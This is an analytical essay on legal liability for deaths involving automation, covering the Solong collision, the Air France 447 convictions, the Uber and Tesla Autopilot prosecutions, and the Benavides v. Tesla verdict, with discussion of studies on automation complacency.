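Mr Justice Baker sentenced Motin to six years in prison on 5 February 2026. The prosecution had argued for "high" culpability, which covers a blatant disregard for a very high risk of death. The judge found that Motin was unaware of the tanker, so he placed the offence at the top of the "medium" category, where the range is three to seven years. He started at seven years and took off one for mitigation, including Motin's good character, his record at sea and some remorse. Motin must serve four years, less the nearly 11 months he had already spent in custody, before he is eligible for release. No appeal is publicly known.

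The mitigation would have counted for more if Motin had not switched off the Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System, which sounds an alarm if the officer on watch does not press a button at set intervals. SOLAS requires the system, and the judge found that Motin had knowingly and routinely sailed without it. This considerably reduced the weight of his good record, because it showed that he had been "a serious accident waiting to happen" well before March 2025.

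The judge said it would be speculative to suggest that the alarm would have prevented the collision. His caution seems right, because the alarm checks only that somebody on the bridge is awake enough to press a button, not that they are looking out of the window. Motin denied having fallen asleep or left the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites “Complacency and Arrogance”* (2026). If he was awake but distracted, he could have pressed the button every time and still hit the tanker.

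### Claims against the shipowner

The tanker's operators sued Solong's owner in London three weeks after the collision, according to Reuters' *Owner of ship that hit U.S. tanker seeks to limit liability* (2025). The owner has since conceded that Motin was guilty of a gross failure of watchkeeping and navigation. But a 1976 maritime convention lets shipowners cap what they pay, with the limit based on the size of the ship. The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* puts the cap at about $20 million, shared among all the claimants. The tanker's owners say their ship was damaged beyond economic repair.

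An owner loses the cap only if its personal act or omission caused the loss, and it either intended such a loss or acted recklessly, knowing that such a loss would probably result. The master's conduct doesn't count unless he is also an owner. The tanker's side argued that Motin's practices had made Solong unseaworthy, and that the owner's senior managers must have known this and done nothing. In May 2026 Mr Justice Baker rejected this defence before trial. He found no basis for alleging that anyone in senior management knew the ship was dangerous, and called the idea "inherently fanciful".

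The judge did reject the owner's argument that its managers would need to have foreseen a collision with Stena Immaculate in particular. He held that foreseeing a collision with some ship would be enough. He also accepted that an owner could lose the cap if it recklessly kept on a master known to navigate dangerously, realising that a collision would probably follow. Counsel found only one English case in which anyone had broken the cap under this convention, and the owner in that case had arranged for his own ship to be sunk.

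The cap exists largely to keep the risk insurable, and in exchange the convention set higher limits than owners had faced before. In this case, though, it leaves the company much better off than its employee. Motin went to prison for not watching, while the company that employed him as the only officer on the bridge owes a sum fixed in advance. The cap also gives owners little financial reason to find out how their masters keep watch, since not knowing helps owners keep their liability capped.

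The accident investigation may reveal more about the company's part. MAIB is examining watchkeeping, staffing and fatigue on both ships, and the use of the area as an anchorage. gCaptain's *UK court upholds virtually unbreakable liability shield in Solong Stena Immaculate collision* reported in May 2026 that the investigation was still under way. MAIB investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the regulations bar the use of its report in proceedings to decide liability.

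### Ships with nobody on board

In both collisions, the autopilot was steering, but nobody had given it the job of watching for other traffic. The human therefore could not claim to have delegated the lookout to the machine, even if the law had allowed him to. It is less clear whether an operator could claim this when a vessel has no crew and has cameras, radar and software to detect other ships.

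On 19 September 2025, X18, an uncrewed survey vessel less than five metres long, sank after colliding with the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend in a wind farm off the east coast of England. According to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), investigators have considered how well the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, and how the law regulates uncrewed vessels. Rule 5 applies to "every vessel", so an uncrewed vessel must still keep a lookout. A person on shore might do this through cameras and microphones, but it is debatable whether that counts as a lookout "by sight and hearing", and whether software could ever keep one without a person watching.

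## The conviction of Air France and Airbus for Flight 447

The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 switched itself off at night over the Atlantic, whereas the autopilots over Ohio and in the North Sea kept steering until the collision. Two pilots then had to fly the aircraft by hand. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Seventeen years later, a Paris court convicted Air France and Airbus, the aircraft's manufacturer, of manslaughter. Both companies blame the pilots and are appealing.

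### The last four minutes

The fullest account of the crash is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, which doesn't apportion blame. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC the captain left the cockpit to two co-pilots. The one at the controls was 32 and had flown 807 hours on that type of aircraft.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the speed on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers also switched to "alternate law", a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

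A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot raised it. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said "we've lost the speeds", then asked him several times to descend. The co-pilot lowered the nose for a while, and the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But at 2:10:51 a stall warning began, and it sounded for 54 seconds while he kept pulling the nose up. By the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

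The warning then stopped because the speed readings had become invalid, even though the stall had worsened. When the co-pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

The BEA's sequence of causes starts with the iced probes, but the rest are things the crew did or failed to do. They made the wrong control inputs, never connected the lost airspeed readings with the procedure for that failure, and never recognised the stall. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that the BEA's director also pointed to problems in how the aircraft presented information, which had made the situation extremely confusing for the crew.

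### Involuntary manslaughter by a company

The French offence is causing a death unintentionally, through clumsiness, inattention, negligence or breach of a legal safety duty. Under the Code pénal's *Article 121-3* (2017), a defendant is negligent if it did not take normal care, given its tasks, skills, power and means. A manufacturer with Airbus's engineers and data therefore has to do more than a flying club. Ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company, whereas prosecutors in England had to prove gross negligence against Solong's master.

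The negligence must also have caused the death. The link can be indirect, but it has to be certain. A reform in 2000 made it harder to prosecute people for causing a death indirectly. If a person only helped to create the situation that led to the death, prosecutors must show either a clearly deliberate breach of a specific safety rule or a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk the person could not have been unaware of. The reform did not extend this protection to companies, so it is easier to convict Airbus of a failure that indirectly caused a death than to convict the manager responsible for it. Airways reports that some Brazilian families were disappointed that no executive had faced charges.

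A company is guilty only if its governing bodies or representatives committed the offence on its behalf. Vicarious liability is not enough, so Air France would not have been guilty merely because its co-pilot flew badly.

An individual faces up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine, according to *Les infractions en droit pénal spécial*, a guide to French criminal law. The maximum fine for a company is five times that, or €225,000. Air France and Airbus take in that much revenue in a few minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

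### The acquittal in 2023

Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, and it went to trial only because families and pilots' unions appealed. At the end of the trial, in late 2022, the prosecutors said there was not enough evidence to convict.

In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies, although it found both negligent. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France. Airbus should have ordered that type of probe replaced after earlier incidents, and should have combined the airlines' reports and noticed the pattern. Air France should have reminded its pilots of those incidents, which might have improved the flight's chances.

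A reminder or a new set of probes might have saved the aircraft, but nobody could show that either certainly would have. Judge Sylvie Daunis said that a "probable causal link" was not enough for a criminal offence.

The companies remained liable in civil law, and the judge set a date to hear outstanding claims. Under French law, a criminal court that acquits a defendant can still rule on the victims' compensation. "We're told Air France, Airbus are responsible, but not guilty," said Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the families. The appeal was mainly about guilt and reputation, since the companies already had to pay.

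The prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at the first trial, but they appealed ten days after the court acquitted both companies. They wanted to let "the full potential of the legal appeals procedure" play out, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). At the second trial, in autumn 2025, they asked for convictions instead.

### The conviction in 2026

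On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. It fined each company the maximum and ordered them to pay the costs of the proceedings (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The judgment is more than 400 pages long, but the court's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) sets out the six failures that led to the convictions.

| Company | Failure | Consequence, according to the court |
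|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Its cockpit fault display did not explain the cause of the failure in the first seconds | The crew lacked a message that would have enabled them to react properly |
| Airbus | It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure | The crew lacked it at 35,000 feet, where experts thought they could still have recovered |
| Airbus | It rated the probe failure "major" instead of "hazardous" | The European regulator did not order changes, and the aircraft kept flying |
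| Airbus | It was slow to inform airlines about the danger | Airlines delayed decisions about training |
| Air France | It gave no training, or unsuitable training, for this situation | The crew could not respond to it |
| Air France | It made poor use of its crews' reports of probe icing in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots did not get the information they needed |

Airbus was at fault for not taking the probes' failures seriously enough and for what it told others about them. None of the six faults was making or fitting a bad probe.

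Both courts found negligence but disagreed about causation. The trial court looked for proof that better equipment or information would have saved the flight. The appeal court treated the pilots' mistakes as part of a sequence that the companies had started. Presiding judge Sylvie Madec said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", as quoted in The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Her court found that each failure had contributed, indirectly but certainly, to the situation in which 228 people died. Such a contribution is easier to prove than the claim that the crew would otherwise have survived.

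The convictions did not depend on whether the pilots were at fault. Much of the evidence against Air France was in its training programmes and files of crew reports, and did not concern the cockpit. An operating company can therefore be guilty of manslaughter for failing to prepare its front-line operators for the moment when the automation stops, even if they then make serious mistakes.

### Whether the pilots' errors caused the crash

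The companies argued that the pilots' errors caused the crash. Airbus said those errors broke the causal chain, so that its own conduct no longer counted as a cause. The court found that the evidence did not support this argument.

The case for blaming the crew has some merit. None of the earlier icing incidents had ended in a crash, so other crews had coped with the same failure, and this crew's handling looks like the important difference. But those incidents also gave the companies warning. A company that knows a failure keeps happening can foresee that a crew will eventually handle it badly, and training is partly meant to prevent that.

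Some of the court's causal links are stronger than others. A plain cockpit message would have repeated what one of the crew had already said aloud, though it might have led them to the right procedure. A stall recovery procedure is most useful to pilots who know that they have stalled, and the BEA found that these pilots did not know. The procedure's defenders could answer that a well-drilled pilot lowers the nose when the warning sounds, without working out why.

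The causal link through the regulator is the hardest to establish with certainty, because it depends on what another organisation would have done. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the BEA's finding that the regulator had analysed the icing events itself, confirmed how severe the failure was, and decided not to make new probes mandatory. A "hazardous" rating from Airbus might have changed that decision. Airbus and Air France had begun replacing the probes anyway, two days before the crash.

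The training failure explains more of what happened in the cockpit. The court went too far in citing an "absence" of training, because the BEA recorded that all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season. The court's other criticism, that the existing training was unsuitable, is more convincing. The families' lawyers say the pilots had no training for such an emergency at high altitude. An exercise flown in different conditions may well have been little help at 35,000 feet, at night, with several alarms sounding.

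The phrase "solely and entirely responsible" is harder to defend. A company can contribute indirectly to a death that also has other causes, and one cause here was surely a pilot who pulled the nose up through 54 seconds of stall warning. A civil jury can divide blame by percentage, as one did between Tesla and a driver in 2025, but a criminal court only has to decide whether each defendant is guilty. The court could therefore find both companies guilty without denying that the pilots may also have been badly at fault.

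### The moral crumple zone

Before the conviction, Flight 447 had become a standard example of blaming the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) used it to describe how people may hold a human responsible for the behaviour of an automated system that the human had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

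Elish, an anthropologist, notes that American news coverage of the BEA's report focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned the probes only later. She argues that the automation helped cause that confusion. Pilots who mostly monitor a computer lose practice at flying by hand, and then have to take over in an emergency. The aircraft's controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing with his stick.

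Her most interesting argument is about how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over when something goes wrong. Under that standard, if the autopilot disconnects and the aircraft then crashes, only the human can have failed.

The companies could object that "little control" is an odd description of a man flying an aircraft by hand. The co-pilot could have lowered the nose at any time. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, but argues that they were in a poor position to use it. Her argument is persuasive for the first half-minute, when the speed readings were false and the messages confusing. It is less persuasive for the long stall warning, although weak training could help to explain the pilots' response to that too.

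The 2026 judgment addresses part of her complaint. The court looked beyond the pilots and convicted the organisations that had trained and equipped them. Danièle Lamy, who leads the families' association and lost her son in the crash, said the judgment had "rehabilitated" the pilots. France's main pilots' union, SNPL, also welcomed it in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

But the verdict, 17 years after the crash, fits Elish's account quite well. She was writing about public blame, not legal liability, and the public had already blamed the pilots for years. She expected such blame to form straight after a well-publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about it nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the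 technicians largely escaped blame.

The pilots' deaths also simplified the case, because nobody could prosecute them. If the co-pilot had survived, a court would probably have treated him as a direct cause of the deaths, and ordinary negligence would have been enough to convict him. The 2000 reform would still have protected an Airbus manager who had underrated the danger years earlier. French law thus makes it easier to convict companies, but among individuals, the person at the controls remains the easiest to convict.

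### The appeal to the Court of Cassation

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus says the conviction contradicts the 2019 decision to drop the case, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the 2023 acquittal. It does not mention that the prosecutors asked for a conviction at the second trial. Air France points out that earlier decisions had twice ruled out its criminal liability, according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*.

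The Court of Cassation decides whether the appeal court applied the law correctly, without re-examining the facts. It can uphold the convictions, annul them or order another trial. The companies' best argument is probably that a failure cannot be a certain cause of a death when the most anyone can say is that avoiding it would have enabled the crew to react properly. No ruling was publicly known by early December 2026. Jakubowicz has said that a third full trial is possible.

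In another French case, the Paris criminal court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter on 28 September 2026, as allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports. A Swiftair aircraft chartered by Air Algérie had crashed in the Sahel in July 2014. The court fined the company €225,000, again the maximum.

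## Two prosecuted drivers in Tempe and Gardena

In two American road crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the drivers supervising the automation survived, unlike the pilots of Flight 447. Prosecutors charged both drivers with homicide offences but did not charge the companies that had built the systems. Both cases ended in plea deals, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court ruled on how the automation affected the drivers' guilt.

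### What the Uber test car detected

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US federal accident investigator, reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

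| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched back and forth between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
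| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded as the software began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

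Uber had deliberately built in the delay that began 1.2 seconds before impact. It had limited how hard the software could brake, and when avoiding a crash required harder braking, the software waited one second in case of a false alarm, without warning the driver. If braking within the limit still couldn't prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber relied on Vasquez to spot the danger herself.

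The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with that braking on, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

### What Vasquez was doing

Phone records show that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

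The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting and could have prevented the collision. That estimate would have helped prosecutors prove causation.

Vasquez told investigators she had been using the tablet that controlled the test system, but its data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she was reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). If that was true, she would look more like a distracted employee than someone watching television at work, but she still wasn't watching the road. Because of the plea deal, nobody had to decide between the two versions.

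### Uber's failures and the decision not to charge it

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and lacking measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

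Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars but removed the colleague who might have stopped a driver from using a phone. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them.

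The local prosecutor's office in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that, after a "very thorough review" of the evidence, there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Polk returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driving seat should have been able to see.

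Polk's decision came more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. The failures the NTSB found at Uber resemble Air France's poor training and poor use of its crews' reports. But French prosecutors had to prove only ordinary negligence, whereas Arizona's homicide offences require at least a gross departure from reasonable care. A jury could reasonably have decided either way on whether Uber's conduct was that bad, so the claim that there was "no basis" for putting the question to a jury is hard to accept without an explanation.

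### Vasquez's plea

Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame. He said a crash was bound to happen with no second employee in the car. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. The two arguments, both reported by Newsday, are compatible, because Uber's bad decisions made drivers more likely to be inattentive but did not require Vasquez to be.

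### The Gardena crash

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was still the driver, both legally and technically. The car left a freeway in the Los Angeles suburb of Gardena, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot* (Krisher and Dazio, 2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a widely sold driver-assistance system. The charging documents did not mention Autopilot, but NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, confirmed that it had been on.

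Aziz Riad first pleaded not guilty. At a preliminary hearing in May 2022, a Tesla engineer testified that sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel, while the crash data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Aziz Riad later pleaded no contest to both counts, which alleged gross negligence. In California, a no-contest plea to a felony has the same effect as a guilty plea. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation.

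That December the court ordered him to pay more than $23,000 in restitution (Dazio, 2023, *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000*). A lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family called this a very small part of their losses. The families had also sued Aziz Riad and Tesla. On the day of the restitution order, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix the system meant to check that drivers are paying attention.

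### The mental element of each offence

Three offences matter here, and they require different states of mind.

Negligent homicide in Arizona requires criminal negligence. The defendant must have failed to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, and that failure must have been a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have noticed. Inattention easily fits this definition because an inattentive person fails to notice risks. A jury would mainly have had to decide whether watching a phone instead of the road was a gross deviation for someone whose job was to watch the road.

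In the plea deal, Vasquez admitted endangerment, which requires recklessness, here the conscious disregard of a substantial risk. That is a more blameworthy state of mind than the original charge required, but endangerment is a less serious crime because the prosecution only has to prove that the defendant put someone in danger of imminent death or injury, not that anyone died.

To prove recklessness at trial, prosecutors would have had to argue that she knew the general danger of letting an experimental car drive through a city with nobody watching. She did not see Herzberg until the end, so she could not have consciously disregarded the risk to Herzberg in particular. There was good evidence that she knew the general danger. Uber had trained her on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and she told investigators that she routinely met jaywalkers during tests.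 About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had disengaged. She took over within three seconds and then switched it on again, so she had a reminder that night that the system could not always drive without her.

Vehicular manslaughter in California requires an unlawful or dangerous act at the wheel and gross negligence. California's standard jury instructions define gross negligence as acting in a reckless way that creates a high risk of death or serious injury, when a reasonable person would have known of that risk. As with gross negligence manslaughter in England, the defendant need not have recognised the danger. Under the instructions, ordinary inattention is not enough. A driver who glances at the radio and misses a red light has probably shown only ordinary negligence, which is a misdemeanour if someone dies.

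The case against Aziz Riad was stronger than that because of his speed. Driving through a red light on a city street at 74 mph is extremely dangerous, and the signs at the end of a freeway give a driver time to slow down. He could have argued that Autopilot was controlling the speed, but the courts in Packin's and Baker's cases had already rejected that argument in other states. He might also have claimed that he reasonably expected the car to stop, but that would have been hard to defend because Autopilot had no function for stopping at traffic lights in 2019.

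Automation did not remove the mental element for either driver, but it changed what prosecutors had to say the driver was careless about. The fault was in leaving the car unsupervised while knowing, or having every reason to know, that it could not be trusted to drive alone, whereas in an ordinary car the fault is in how the person drives.

### Experiments on supervising automation

That reasoning assumes that people can supervise a car properly if they try, but there is a lot of evidence that they can't do it for long. The NTSB reviewed decades of research on pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". People also get worse at it as the machine gets better, because a system that seldom fails gives them little reason to keep checking. If this is right, the law may be punishing drivers for a lapse that most people would eventually have.

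*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) gives this objection its best support. In the experiment, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The vehicle ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large garbage bag, and the automated car did not react. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. Many had apparently expected the car to avoid it.

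For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 drivers in Massachusetts for a month. Ten of the drivers had a Volvo that could both steer within its lane and control its speed. With that system on, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, at the end of the month as at the start. By then they were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with the system on as when driving manually. These ratios are rough because they come from only ten drivers, but the change over time is what the complacency research predicts.

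In 2024 the IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute, published a similar study of 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within seconds, but as the weeks passed, they looked away and did other things more often around the time of the warnings. They seem to have learned how to stop the warnings without watching the road much more.

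### Whether the drivers chose to look away

Prosecutors can reply that these drivers did more than lose concentration. Vasquez had a television show playing, whereas someone whose mind wanders while she watches an empty road has tried to do the job. The timing also makes complacency a weaker excuse. Her account began streaming at 9.16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so the monotony of that evening's drive cannot explain why she started the show. Her 73 earlier trips on the same route may have convinced her that the car rarely needed help, which would explain her decision but not by itself excuse it.

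The NTSB did not draw this line very clearly. It called one of her earlier glances, which lasted 26.5 seconds, a clear example of deliberate distraction, but it also described her prolonged distraction as a "typical effect of automation complacency". Both descriptions can be true, because the month-long studies suggest that complacency often makes people more willing to pick up a phone, not just more likely to daydream. Under criminal law, though, picking up the phone is still a choice, and she could have avoided it without unusual powers of concentration.

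This reply is weaker against Aziz Riad, because the public evidence does not show that he was looking at anything else. He had a hand on the wheel and no foot on the brake, so he might have been watching the road and expecting the car to act, like the 21 people on the test track. But their obstacle appeared suddenly, while he had the whole approach to the end of the freeway to notice that his car wasn't slowing down. A trial would have had to examine what he saw and when. The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reports that Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told the AP that the law has to balance two correct arguments, that people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle and that nothing suggests Aziz Riad meant to kill anyone. Smith added that Tesla's engineers arguably should know that people will trust such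 a system too much.

The experiments are better evidence against the companies than for the drivers. Nobody can predict whether a particular driver will pick up a phone on a particular night, but a company with hundreds of test drivers or hundreds of thousands of customers can be nearly certain that some of them will. It can also reduce the risk, for example with cameras that track the driver's eyes, a second person in the car, or software that won't run on city streets. Uber brought back the second person and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, but only after Herzberg's death. Criminal law could hold both the driver and the company responsible, but in these two cases prosecutors charged only the drivers. Legislators can instead give the user immunity, as Britain has done for some automated vehicles.

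### Later prosecutions

American prosecutors have continued to charge drivers. ABC News' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E* reports that the driver faced charges including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. Investigators believed she was using Ford's BlueCruise system at about 71 mph. Texas prosecutors charged a man with manslaughter after his Tesla, with its driver-assistance system operating, drove into a house near Houston and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). These charges reflect what prosecutors think they can prove and don't settle what the law requires.

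China's Supreme People's Court has given a reasoned answer, though in an easier case. In September 2025, a man surnamed Wang switched on his car's Level 2 system in Zhejiang province after drinking, then moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. He had fitted a device that imitated a hand on the wheel. The car eventually stopped and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police. The trial court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and 15 days in detention, and fined him 4,000 yuan, about $580 (China Daily, 2026).

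The legal question was whether someone not physically controlling the car could be guilty of dangerous driving. According to Shangbao (2026), China's top court answered that driver assistance "cannot replace the human driver as the subject of driving", and that anyone who switches it on and deliberately evades its monitoring is fully liable, wherever they sit. The New Jersey court told Packin nearly the same thing in 1969. The Chinese court published the decision in February 2026 as a "guiding case". Chinese judges do not generally have to follow earlier decisions, but the top court designates guiding cases for all courts to follow in similar disputes (The ECLR Hub, 2023).

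Wang had climbed out of the driving seat, so he had little reason to complain that the law demanded too much vigilance. His case gives little guidance on how to treat a sober driver who is watching the road but reacts too late. A Chinese law article, *Criminal Liability for Traffic Accidents in the Scenario of AI-Assisted Driving*, proposes that courts first ask how far such a driver was entitled to rely on the system, and only then whether the driver breached a duty to take over. The article also argues that carmakers and AI providers could be guilty of negligently causing death when a technical defect leads to a crash, but that courts should apply this liability more narrowly when the driver was also negligent.

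## The Tesla Autopilot verdict in Benavides

In August 2025, in the civil case *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami held both a driver and the manufacturer responsible for a crash, which the prosecutors in Tempe and Gardena had not done. The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla has appealed.

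### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, from his office about 100 miles away. He was on the phone with American Airlines trying to book a flight, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he overrode it.

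McGee dropped the phone and reached to the floor for it. The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. His car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, set out the evidence before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and showed only a visual alert. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away,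 a distance the car would cover in about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

### The claims that reached the jury

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla on four grounds, and Judge Bloom dismissed two of them before trial. One alleged a manufacturing defect, meaning that the car differed from its design, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of that. They suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects and asked the judge to wait because the technology was so new, but she refused.

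The other claim was negligent misrepresentation, which in Florida requires claimants to show that they themselves relied on the false statement. Even if McGee had relied on Tesla's marketing, the people he hit had not.

The remaining claims were design defect and failure to warn, both forms of strict liability. In Florida, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should not have worked on roads it was not designed for, that it did too little to make drivers pay attention, and that the car should have braked for the Tahoe. They also had to prove that a defect was probably a substantial factor in causing the injuries.

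Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and that everybody knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Judge Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and she decided that reasonable people could disagree. McGee had testified that he thought of the system as a "copilot" that would "avoid crashes".

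Tesla's manual warned of death or serious injury, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, not reading a warning usually defeats a claim that it was inadequate. The judge still left the question to the jury because the manual was electronic and an expert said drivers would find it hard to get at. She treated the messages on the car's display as instructions rather than warnings, because they told drivers to pay attention but did not say what could happen if they didn't.

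### Driver monitoring

Autopilot checked for an attentive driver by sensing force on the steering wheel. Owners swapped tips for fooling it, such as wedging an orange into the wheel, according to Marquette's law blog. A driver who ignored the audible warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot. The driver could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive.

McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. On the day of the crash, he had already had one and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot or give him more training.

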